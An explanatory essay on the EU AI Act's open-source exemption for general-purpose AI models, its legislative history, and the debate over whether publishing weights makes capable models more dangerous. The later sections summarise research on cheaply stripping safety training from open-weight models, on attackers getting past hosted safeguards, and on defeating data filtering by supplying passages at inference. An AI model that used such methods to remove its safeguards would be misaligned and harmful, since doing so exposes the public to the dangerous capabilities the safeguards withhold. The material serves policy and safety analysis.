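# The AI safety case against broad open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

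## What does the AI Act exempt, and how did the exemption come about?

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but one chapter places duties on the developers of large general-purpose models. Some of those developers publish their models for anyone to download, so legislators had to decide whether they should have the same duties as developers who sell access. During the negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, joined other safety-oriented groups in arguing that the duties should be the same for highly capable models. The Act as passed exempts open-source models from some duties unless they have "systemic risk", a category that roughly covers the most capable models.

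A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence terms.

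A model can have openly available weights, and be widely called open source, but still fail the Act's test because of its licence. Meta put the weights of Llama 3.1 online in 2024, but its licence required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, which Meta could refuse. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a user threshold of this kind among the terms that disqualify a licence from being free and open-source.

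The Act's category for large models is the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as GPAI if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The first proposed threshold was 10^22, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recorded at the time. The Commission raised it tenfold after concluding that its examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits and were not representative of the models the Act was meant to cover. Many small open models therefore need no exemption, because the GPAI chapter does not apply to them.

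The provider of a GPAI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Uploading a model's weights to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the developer, not the hosting site, is then the provider.

### The exemption and its limit

Article 53(1) requires every GPAI provider to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for qualifying open-source models. Article 54(6) also exempts non-EU providers of these models from having to appoint a representative in the EU.

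| Duty | Ordinary GPAI model, other licence | Ordinary GPAI model, free and open-source | GPAI model with systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for authorities that request it: Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build the model into their own systems: Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law: Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
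| Publish a summary of the training content: Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU: Art. 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model: Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |

The official consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, sets two conditions for the exemption. The licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution" of the model, and the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage. Training data is not on that list, so a provider can meet both conditions and still reveal very little about what the model learned from. This is the European Commission's reason for still requiring a copyright policy and a training summary.

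The Act then limits the exemption with a systemic-risk carve-back: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The legislators explain in the preamble (reproduced as the European Commission's *Recital 104*) that where a model may present a systemic risk, its transparency and open-source licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the provider from the Act's obligations.

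The exemption mainly relieves open-source providers of paperwork. No provider of an ordinary GPAI model, open or closed, has a duty under this chapter to test the model for dangerous capabilities or to reduce the risks it finds. The paperwork does have some value for safety, because the technical file must describe how the provider tested the model and what the evaluations found, and the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises GPAI models) can request the file from any non-exempt provider. An exempt provider must still cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3), but need not have a file ready.

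### How a model comes to have systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the Commission's figure for an ordinary GPAI model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold, or after learning that it will, which may be before training has finished. The total includes computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data. If the provider distilled the model from a larger "parent" model,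 meaning it trained the model on the parent's outputs, the Commission's guidelines do not require it to count the computing that went into the parent.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot rely on safeguards to make its case, because in the Commission's view a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks that must be continually assessed.

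The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the Commission gives as examples evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. Under the Act's text, an open-source licence does not prevent a model from being classified by either route.

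Article 55 then adds four duties, which the law firm Hogan Lovells lists beside the ordinary ones in its chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it.

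These duties fall on the original developer and rarely pass to someone who downloads the weights and changes them. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level. Someone who fine-tunes a large open-weight model on a modest budget would therefore normally take on no GPAI duties.

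Article 2(12) is often confused with the exemption in Article 53(2), but it applies to AI systems, which are finished applications such as chatbots or recruitment tools. A model is only a component of a system until someone adds an interface and whatever else users need. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the entire Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the prohibited practices of Article 5, or are subject to the transparency rules of Article 50, which cover things like chatbots and deepfakes. This exemption is much broader than the one in Article 53(2), but it does not remove the duties of a GPAI provider.

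### What the Commission accepts as free and open-source

Article 53(2) leaves a lot to interpretation, and most of the detail is in the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. These do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The exemption applies only if the licence grants all four rights: access, use, modification and redistribution. Besides the user threshold, the European Commission's examples of disqualifying terms are limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, and requirements to buy a separate commercial licence for certain uses. A licensor may require credit and may require anyone who passes on a modified version to use the same or comparable terms. A provider may also check users' identities before a download, as long as the checks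 do not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

The Commission also accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. This is surprising because the Open Source Initiative, whose definition most software developers treat as the standard, does not allow a licence to rule out any field of use. It is also slightly at odds with another passage in the guidelines, which describes a qualifying licence as free of nearly all usage restrictions. In practice, a developer seems able to forbid weapons work, for example, and keep the exemption.

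The Commission also requires an exempt model to be free of charge. Article 53(2) doesn't contain this condition; the Commission takes it from recital 103, part of the Act's preamble. A model doesn't qualify if its provider charges for it, offers a dual licence under which academics use it free and businesses pay, requires users to buy support, or hosts it only on a site that charges users or shows them paid advertisements. The Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment too, unless the data is used solely to keep the model secure. Providers can still sell optional services, including premium versions with extra features, as long as the open model remains freely usable without them.

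### The 2026 amendments

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

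A week before enforcement began, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but left Article 2(12) and Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so the exemption, the carve-back and the 10^25 threshold have not changed since 2024. It did change some related provisions. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice (a voluntary rulebook that providers can use to show compliance) general validity across the EU. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result.

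The European Union also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban applies to open-source systems because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover practices that Article 5 prohibits. Under the preamble, however, if users get around a system's safeguards, the corrective measures required of the provider should be reasonable given how it distributed the system, for example as open source.

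### From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 deal

The exemption for models came late. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. It did not mention open source and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and Parliament added that chapter later, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts.

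The Council adopted its position first, in December 2022. It covered "general purpose AI systems" however the provider released them, "including as open source software". If people might use such a system for high-risk purposes, it would have had to meet requirements for high-risk AI once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith, but not just by releasing the system openly.

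Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted free and open-source "AI components" unless a provider placed them on the market as part of a high-risk system, a prohibited one or one with transparency duties. Article 2(12) of the final Act recognisably derives from that clause. But Parliament's exemption did not apply to foundation models, its term for roughly what became GPAI models. Whatever the licence, their providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, document the model and register it in an EU database. A coalition of open-source organisations objected that these requirements were too much for open-source developers.

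In the autumn the negotiators turned to a tiered scheme, with heavier duties for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy opposed it. In a joint paper of November 2023, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no sanctions at first, and wanted the law to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology. If they had succeeded, the law would have imposed few duties on models, so an open-source exemption from those duties would have had little to cover.

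The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding rules and split them into the Act's two current tiers. The lower tier set transparency and copyright duties for all GPAI providers, and the upper tier added safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The deal also introduced relief for open-source models in the lower tier. Neither the Council's position nor Parliament's had offered general-purpose models anything similar, but the duties in that tier were far lighter than the ones Parliament had wanted for all foundation models.

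Lawyers were still adjusting the wording afterwards. An earlier version, preserved as Algolia's *Article 52c*, lifted every duty in the first paragraph except the copyright policy and the training summary, which has the same effect as the final rule. It covered models under a "free and open licence", which became a "free and open-source licence" in the final text.

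## What did safety advocates ask for, and what did their opponents answer?

Safety advocates agreed that publishing a model's weights should not by itself excuse the developer of a highly capable model from safety duties. They disagreed about which models those duties should cover and whether the law should ever stop a developer from publishing weights. Most of their opponents wanted lighter duties for open models, not a complete exemption.

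### What FLI asked for

In October 2022 the Future of Life Institute (2022) and nine other civil society groups signed a letter calling for legal duties on the providers of general-purpose systems. The letter, which appears in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), proposed that providers and users share responsibility according to their "level of control, resources and capabilities". It described the providers as a handful of companies with huge computing resources, and much of FLI's later case depends on that description.

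FLI published its detailed demands in July 2023, as the EU institutions began to negotiate the final text. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, however the provider releases it, "including as open-source software". The phrase is almost identical to the Council's. The paper has no separate section on open source, but under its definition every duty it proposed would apply equally to developers who publish weights and those who sell access.

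Brakel and Uuk wanted to extend Parliament's requirements for foundation models to all general-purpose systems. They also wanted providers to run "know-your-customer" checks, which banks use to find out who their clients are and what they are doing. An accredited outside body would have to assess each system before deployment, whereas the Council would have let providers assess their own systems. Providers would also have to tell the AI Office how they planned to release systems still in development. The paper set no threshold of size or computing power below which a general-purpose system would be exempt from these duties.

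In *Protect the EU AI Act* (November 2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opposed a different exemption. France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave all foundation models, open and closed, to voluntary codes. FLI objected that companies can ignore such codes, and that a business building an application cannot fix bad training data or missing tests in the underlying model. The post did not discuss open source.

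FLI addressed open weights directly in March 2025, in advice to the US government. Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, proposed export controls on a small category of frontier models, such as those that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, and wrote that "there should not be an open-source exception". This proposal covers far fewer models than the 2023 paper but is stricter for those models, because a developer barred from exporting a model can hardly post its weights for anyone abroad to download.

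### From a pause on releases to evaluations only

The strictest proposal came from David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, who had previously worked at Meta. Four days before the political deal of December 2023, his *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) called for "no exemptions" and for a pause on all new open-weight releases until developers met conditions including registration, independent audits and watermarking of model outputs. Developers would also have to ensure that removing a model's safety features cost about as much as training a similar model from scratch. Techniques for this were still at an early stage in 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, so the pause, if adopted, would probably still be in force.

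Harris had started by looking for rules specific to open models, but concluded that nearly all the rules worth having made sense for closed models too, though developers of closed models would find them much easier to meet. Harris favoured thresholds, and a model would count as higher-risk if it met any one of several criteria. One was 10^26 training operations, ten times the Act's figure for systemic risk. Others, which many much weaker models would meet, were a training cost above $100,000 and a size above 10 billion parameters. Harris also wanted developers to be liable for foreseeable misuse, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face to bear some of that liability.

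The Future Society, a non-profit that had signed the 2022 letter, proposed a narrower scheme in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), which divided the field into three tiers. Cutting-edge models, then made by about ten providers, would have to meet every requirement. Other general-purpose models, from about 14 providers (six of them also in the top group), would have to meet some requirements, and the more than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have to meet fewer still. The tiers were based on how general a model's capabilities were, with training compute as a rough measure, so releasing a model openly would not move it to a lower tier. The Future Society also proposed extra measures for "open source governance", but the paper's summary does not describe them.

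Harry Law and Sebastien Krier, who both worked at Google DeepMind, wanted to leave the open models of 2023 unrestricted. In *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act* (2023), they thought extreme dangers, for instance in biosecurity, had not yet arrived but probably would within years. They therefore wanted regulators to start building safety evaluations immediately, but to apply them only to future open models "demonstrably more complex, capable, and dangerous" than existing ones. If a model showed alarming capabilities, they thought its release should be reconsidered. They also favoured documentation rules for all foundation models, and "structured access", which lets researchers examine a model through a controlled channel without necessarily holding its weights.

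ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, was mainly concerned with a different rule, Parliament's exemption for open-source AI components. In *AIA Trilogue Topics*, Muller and Rebrean noted that this exemption already left out foundation models, but they criticised it because nobody had settled what "open source" means for AI, so companies could claim the label to escape the law. They also warned that an exempt training dataset might be unrepresentative and lead to discrimination once someone used it in a high-risk system. They would accept an exemption only with a strict definition, a review of which duties open developers could feasibly meet, and a way for authorities to intervene if the risks grew too large.

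The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, returned to the question after the Act had passed. Its 2026 submission proposed minimal restrictions for models below certain risk thresholds and progressively stronger evidence of safety for those above them. Some frontier weights would be available only to verified researchers. The think tank had already written in *Beyond the binary* that developers should open models only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". It went further in its recommendations for South Korea, where it called for a ban on open-sourcing high-risk systems.

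The Centre for Future Generations and Law and Krier would both test the most capable models, but they place the burden of proof differently. Law and Krier would allow release unless the tests revealed a danger, while the Centre would hold an advanced model back until its developer had shown that release was safe enough. If the tests were inconclusive, which may be common, the model would probably be published under Law and Krier's proposal but not under the Centre's.

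### Could a provider of downloadable weights know its customers?

FLI's know-your-customer clause might have effectively banned open weights, though FLI never said it wanted a ban. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. Company A keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet, while company B posts its weights online under a free and open-source licence. Under the clause, which Brakel and Uuk drafted, both companies would have to record how each business using their model intends to use and modify it. They would then have to check regularly that the business was keeping to its declared use. If they found a risk, they would have to "restrict or withdraw access", ask the business to change course, or take other appropriate action.

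Company A can ask customers questions when they open an account, monitor their requests and close the account if necessary.

Company B can partly manage the first step by making people fill in a form before they download the weights. But its licence lets them pass the weights on to others, who never see the form. B could forbid redistribution, but then the licence would no longer be free and open-source. The regular checks are harder still, because the model runs on other people's machines, where B can't see how they use it. B could ask businesses to send reports, and honest ones might comply.

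If B learns of a problem, it can write to the user, sue for breach of licence or ask hosting sites to remove a modified copy, but it cannot take back a copy that someone already has.

A lenient regulator might accept this. The clause lists withdrawing access as one option among several, and the accompanying recital limits the checks to what is "necessary and proportionate". Brakel and Uuk also expected the checks to apply to a select number of customers. They suggested that businesses using a system should report risky events to its provider, which a business running downloaded weights could do. Read literally, however, the clause would require B to make checks throughout the model's life on businesses it cannot identify. This would amount to a ban on publishing weights without restrictions, though B could still share them under contract with known customers. Because FLI's definition had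 no threshold, the ban would apply to small general-purpose models as well as large ones.

FLI probably did not intend this. Brakel and Uuk cited OpenAI and Microsoft as companies that supported such checks, and the product they discussed was GPT, which customers use through OpenAI's servers. But the problem was already known. The Council's draft had offered relief to developers who banned misuse and prevented it, and Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022) had called preventing misuse "completely impossible" for open-source developers once they release a model.

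Harris avoided the difficulty by putting the know-your-customer duty on companies that sell powerful AI hardware and cloud computing, which can know their customers even when the model's developer cannot. The duty would hinder someone who needs a data centre, but not someone running a small model on a laptop.

FLI's other demands are much easier to reconcile with open release. Before releasing the weights, a developer can have an outside body assess the model and tell the AI Office when it plans to publish. An assessor could still refuse to certify a model because its safeguards would not remain effective after publication, but that judgement would apply only to that model.

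### Duties designed for companies with products

The opponents' most concrete complaint was that legislators had written the duties with commercial products in mind. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) introduced a joint paper by six organisations, including GitHub, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that began as a volunteer project. That paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, went through Parliament's requirements for foundation models one at a time.

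The opponents thought the largest obstacle was the quality management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know both the law and the technology. Outside auditors cost money. Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately measure how much energy a training run uses, and open projects often borrow their clusters. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept the files.

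FLI responded to complaints about cost by saying that the developers could afford it. Brakel and Uuk described these developers as almost exclusively large multinationals, "the most well-funded companies globally", and argued that duties on them would spare the smaller European firms that build on their models. That argument is good for OpenAI or Google but poor for EleutherAI, which FLI's definition would also have covered. EleutherAI and its partners counted several hundred open models that met the draft Act's definition of a foundation model, so the law would have covered far more than a handful of rich companies.

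Tiers deal with most of this objection, because few volunteer groups can afford to train a model near the frontier. The Future of Life Institute (2025) later proposed tiers itself in a briefing for the AI Action Summit, which called for stricter standards for more dangerous systems and argued that nobody would test nuclear reactors in the same category as sandwiches. Harris's thresholds are less helpful here, because they would have counted EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, as higher-risk on size alone.

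EleutherAI and its coalition partners accepted baseline duties of risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency for all foundation models on the market or in service, so they were not asking for a full exemption. They wanted the heavier duties, such as quality management, to apply only to models that were commercially deployed or exceeded a threshold set by the AI Office. The Future Society proposed something similar two months later.

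However, the same paper recommended that uploading open-source components to a public repository should not count as placing them on the market. Combined with the baseline, this might have let a non-commercial developer publish even a very capable model with no duties. The Commission has since taken the opposite view of uploads.

LAION, a non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models and also belonged to the coalition, had made a similar request in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. It asked legislators to exempt open models "where appropriate" from rules intended for closed models offered as a service. It also wanted public supercomputing facilities where researchers could test the highest-risk systems under strict security.

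Brookings went further than either, and would have exempted open-source AI until someone used it for a high-risk application. It warned that open-source developers could not be sure how national regulators would interpret the Act, and that a company might sue them if a product it had built on their model failed disastrously. It argued that these liability risks would give developers a significant reason not to release their models. Regulating applications works reasonably well when an employer screens job applicants with an open model, because regulators can find and fine the employer, but it does little to stop a criminal group that ignores the rules. FLI's November 2023 post made the related point that restricting how a technology is developed and distributed can limit the damage even when it falls into the wrong hands.

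### Research and market power

Opponents also argued that the rules would reduce safety by discouraging the research that open models make possible. Mozilla (2022) warned that putting the full compliance burden on open-source publishers could stifle safety and security research. The coalition gave the example of Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into illustrations and tended to sexualise women. The app used an open image model trained on a public LAION dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find images that encouraged this behaviour, which nobody outside the company could have done with a closed model.

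The example is good, but it depended on open training data, which many open-weight developers do not publish. Downloadable weights are still useful for research because anyone can study or retrain the model without asking the company that made it.

Advocates proposed to replace this freedom with supervised access. Brakel and Uuk wanted the AI Office to be able to give vetted researchers access to advanced models, and Harris wanted such access to begin before release. This would help a university laboratory, but an informal group like the early EleutherAI might not pass the vetting. How much research would suffer again depends on the threshold. The coalition's main examples were models built for study, such as EleutherAI's Pythia series, and a rule that covered only frontier models would not affect them.

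The last objection was that regulation would concentrate market power, because if compliance is expensive, only large companies can afford it. Brookings predicted that regulating open models would concentrate control over AI in the big technology firms, and LAION added that Europe would come to depend on a few foreign suppliers. The argument continued after the negotiations ended. In 2025, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warned of "digital feudalism" if the most capable models stayed behind paywalls.

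Among the advocates, Brakel and Uuk replied that money, talent and computing power had already concentrated the market, and that regulation would not decide Europe's place in it. Harris proposed publicly funded infrastructure for building powerful closed models, along with limits on companies that shut out competitors. Van Beek also called for antitrust enforcement. Muller and Rebrean argued that an exemption could make open source less competitive, because companies that need compliant high-risk products would struggle to use open-source components that do not meet the Act's standards.

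These replies answer the claim that duties would create a concentrated market better than they answer the claim that closing the best models would keep it concentrated. A small company can adapt a downloaded model without anyone's permission, and antitrust law gives it no equivalent freedom. Public infrastructure might, but someone would first have to pay for it. The Centre for Future Generations came closest to a practical answer, proposing that European governments direct some of their roughly €2 trillion in annual procurement towards European open-weight developers. But its plan would still keep some frontier weights from ordinary businesses, which would have to buy access from the companies that hold them.

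## Does publishing the weights make a capable model more dangerous?

Safety advocates wanted equal duties for open and closed models because they thought a dangerous model becomes harder to control once anyone can download it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can monitor users, ban accounts and limit the number of requests only while it hosts the model.
2. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them.
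3. Nobody can recall or repair the copies that people have already downloaded.
4. The model gives real help towards serious harm, beyond what people can already get elsewhere.
5. Therefore, the last reliable check on the model comes before its release.

The claims about hosting, safeguards and recall are true of almost any open-weight model, including models too weak to hurt anyone. Most of the disagreement is about whether a model gives real help towards serious harm, which varies from model to model. The conclusion also assumes that a reliable pre-release check exists, which is doubtful.

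### A flaw found a month after release

Suppose a company releases a model, and a month later an outside researcher finds that it can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's computers. The company's own tests missed this.

If the company hosts the model, it can start blocking such requests the same day. It can also search its records for customers who already made them, close their accounts, and switch the model off if the block doesn't work. These steps can prevent much of the harm that would have followed, though they don't undo any harm from the first month.

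A company that finds a flaw in a model after publishing its weights can release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the old one. Most businesses would probably switch. But anyone who kept the original can go on using it, and the company has no record of what they ask it. The company must also decide whether to announce the flaw, because a warning would help hospitals prepare but would also tell everyone with an old copy what to try.

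*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government asked the AI company Anthropic to restrict access to its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Once its weights were online, no government could have withdrawn K3 in the same way.

### Monitoring and recall

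The broadest review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. They conclude that nobody can recall every copy of a published model. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which hinders casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find the model elsewhere. Developers also cannot make users install a fix, so a product that contains the model keeps the model's flaws until the product's maker updates it. A published model becomes less attractive as better ones appear, but it keeps any dangerous abilities it had.

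Hosting does not stop every attack. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. On a hosted model, though, the developer may notice the repeated attempts and step in. Publication permanently removes that option, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

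A model's size slightly limits the danger of publishing its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026), which is far too many for an ordinary laptop. Many people will therefore use such models through a cloud company, which could monitor them if it chose to. But a criminal group with some money can rent machines and run the model itself, so the size mainly hinders amateurs.

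### The cost of removing safeguards

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals gains access to it.

Removing a model's safety training is cheap once its weights are public. Lermen and colleagues did it to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Before releasing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the safety training from a version of it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version refused almost no unsafe requests and could still perform as well as the original on general benchmarks. The paper also notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.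 Once someone publishes such a version, others can download it instead of repeating the work.

Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, so refusals still prevent some casual misuse. But the advocates worry mostly about determined attackers, and trained refusals offer little protection against them. When AISI tested recent open models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testing.

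People can remove safeguards from closed models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that did so through the service the developer offered for customising its model. The developer can shut down such a service, but nobody can stop people from altering published weights they already have.

### How much does a release add?

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. A model that only repeats what is in a library textbook adds little, even with no safeguards. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate in 2024, when they argued that research had not yet shown how much of it open models posed compared with existing tools such as search engines. That same year the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting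 open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to act as models improved.

In a study dated August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They played this attacker by removing the model's refusals and training it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

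In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of four internal benchmarks and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model already available to download. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "high" risk level, the level at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open models already offered, and OpenAI released it.

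The study is useful mainly because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into, as well as the version the developer planned to publish. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it gave extra training to its own model and not to the rival open models, a flaw that works against the company because it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. A larger weakness is that benchmarks are only a rough guide to whether someone could produce a weapon in a laboratory.

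Judging releases by marginal risk also has a problem, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer accepts a release that scores 4 points above the best open model on some dangerous task. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 40 points higher, although no developer approved an increase of more than 4. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning in general terms. A developer can avoid the problem by also comparing its model with a fixed danger level, as OpenAI did.

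### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary data. Others learned from data that had been filtered to remove documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a second program to judge the content of some of the suspect documents, and even this took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

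The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million words and word fragments of relevant text. Earlier defences usually failed within several hundred steps.

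O'Brien and colleagues found one serious weakness, which is that a filtered model could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker could therefore make up for the missing knowledge by giving the model a search tool. Adding another kind of defence helped, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The researchers point out that a model may add little in such cases, because the attacker could have read the passage without it. This is less reassuring if the attacker needs help to understand the passage.

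Their attacks also used little compute, each taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The attacker OpenAI imagined could use far more. The experiment is good evidence that filtering makes a small model harder to misuse, but a well-funded group might still succeed, and larger models may infer more of what the filter removed.

How much data a developer removes from training seems to matter. OpenAI had filtered harmful content from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biology. A model can probably still learn most of what a large dataset contains from half of it.

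Filtering may be harder for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, before publishing its weights. In Moonshot's in-house test, which required models to exploit real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so even the unfiltered version would have scored only about 5 points higher than a model people could already download.

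### How far behind are open models?

An open model adds less new ability if a closed model with the same skills is already on sale, although the closed model's developer can maintain its safeguards. The time open models take to catch up therefore matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index of ability. Two other estimates cover only hacking. One is from AISI, and the other is from the research group Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

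| Open-weight model | Ability | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 71 days at release | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 130 days at release | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
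| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Raschka's figures understate how far open-weight models trail the companies' best models, because a company may have reached the same score earlier with a model it kept private. The figures also show no steady trend, although AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2.

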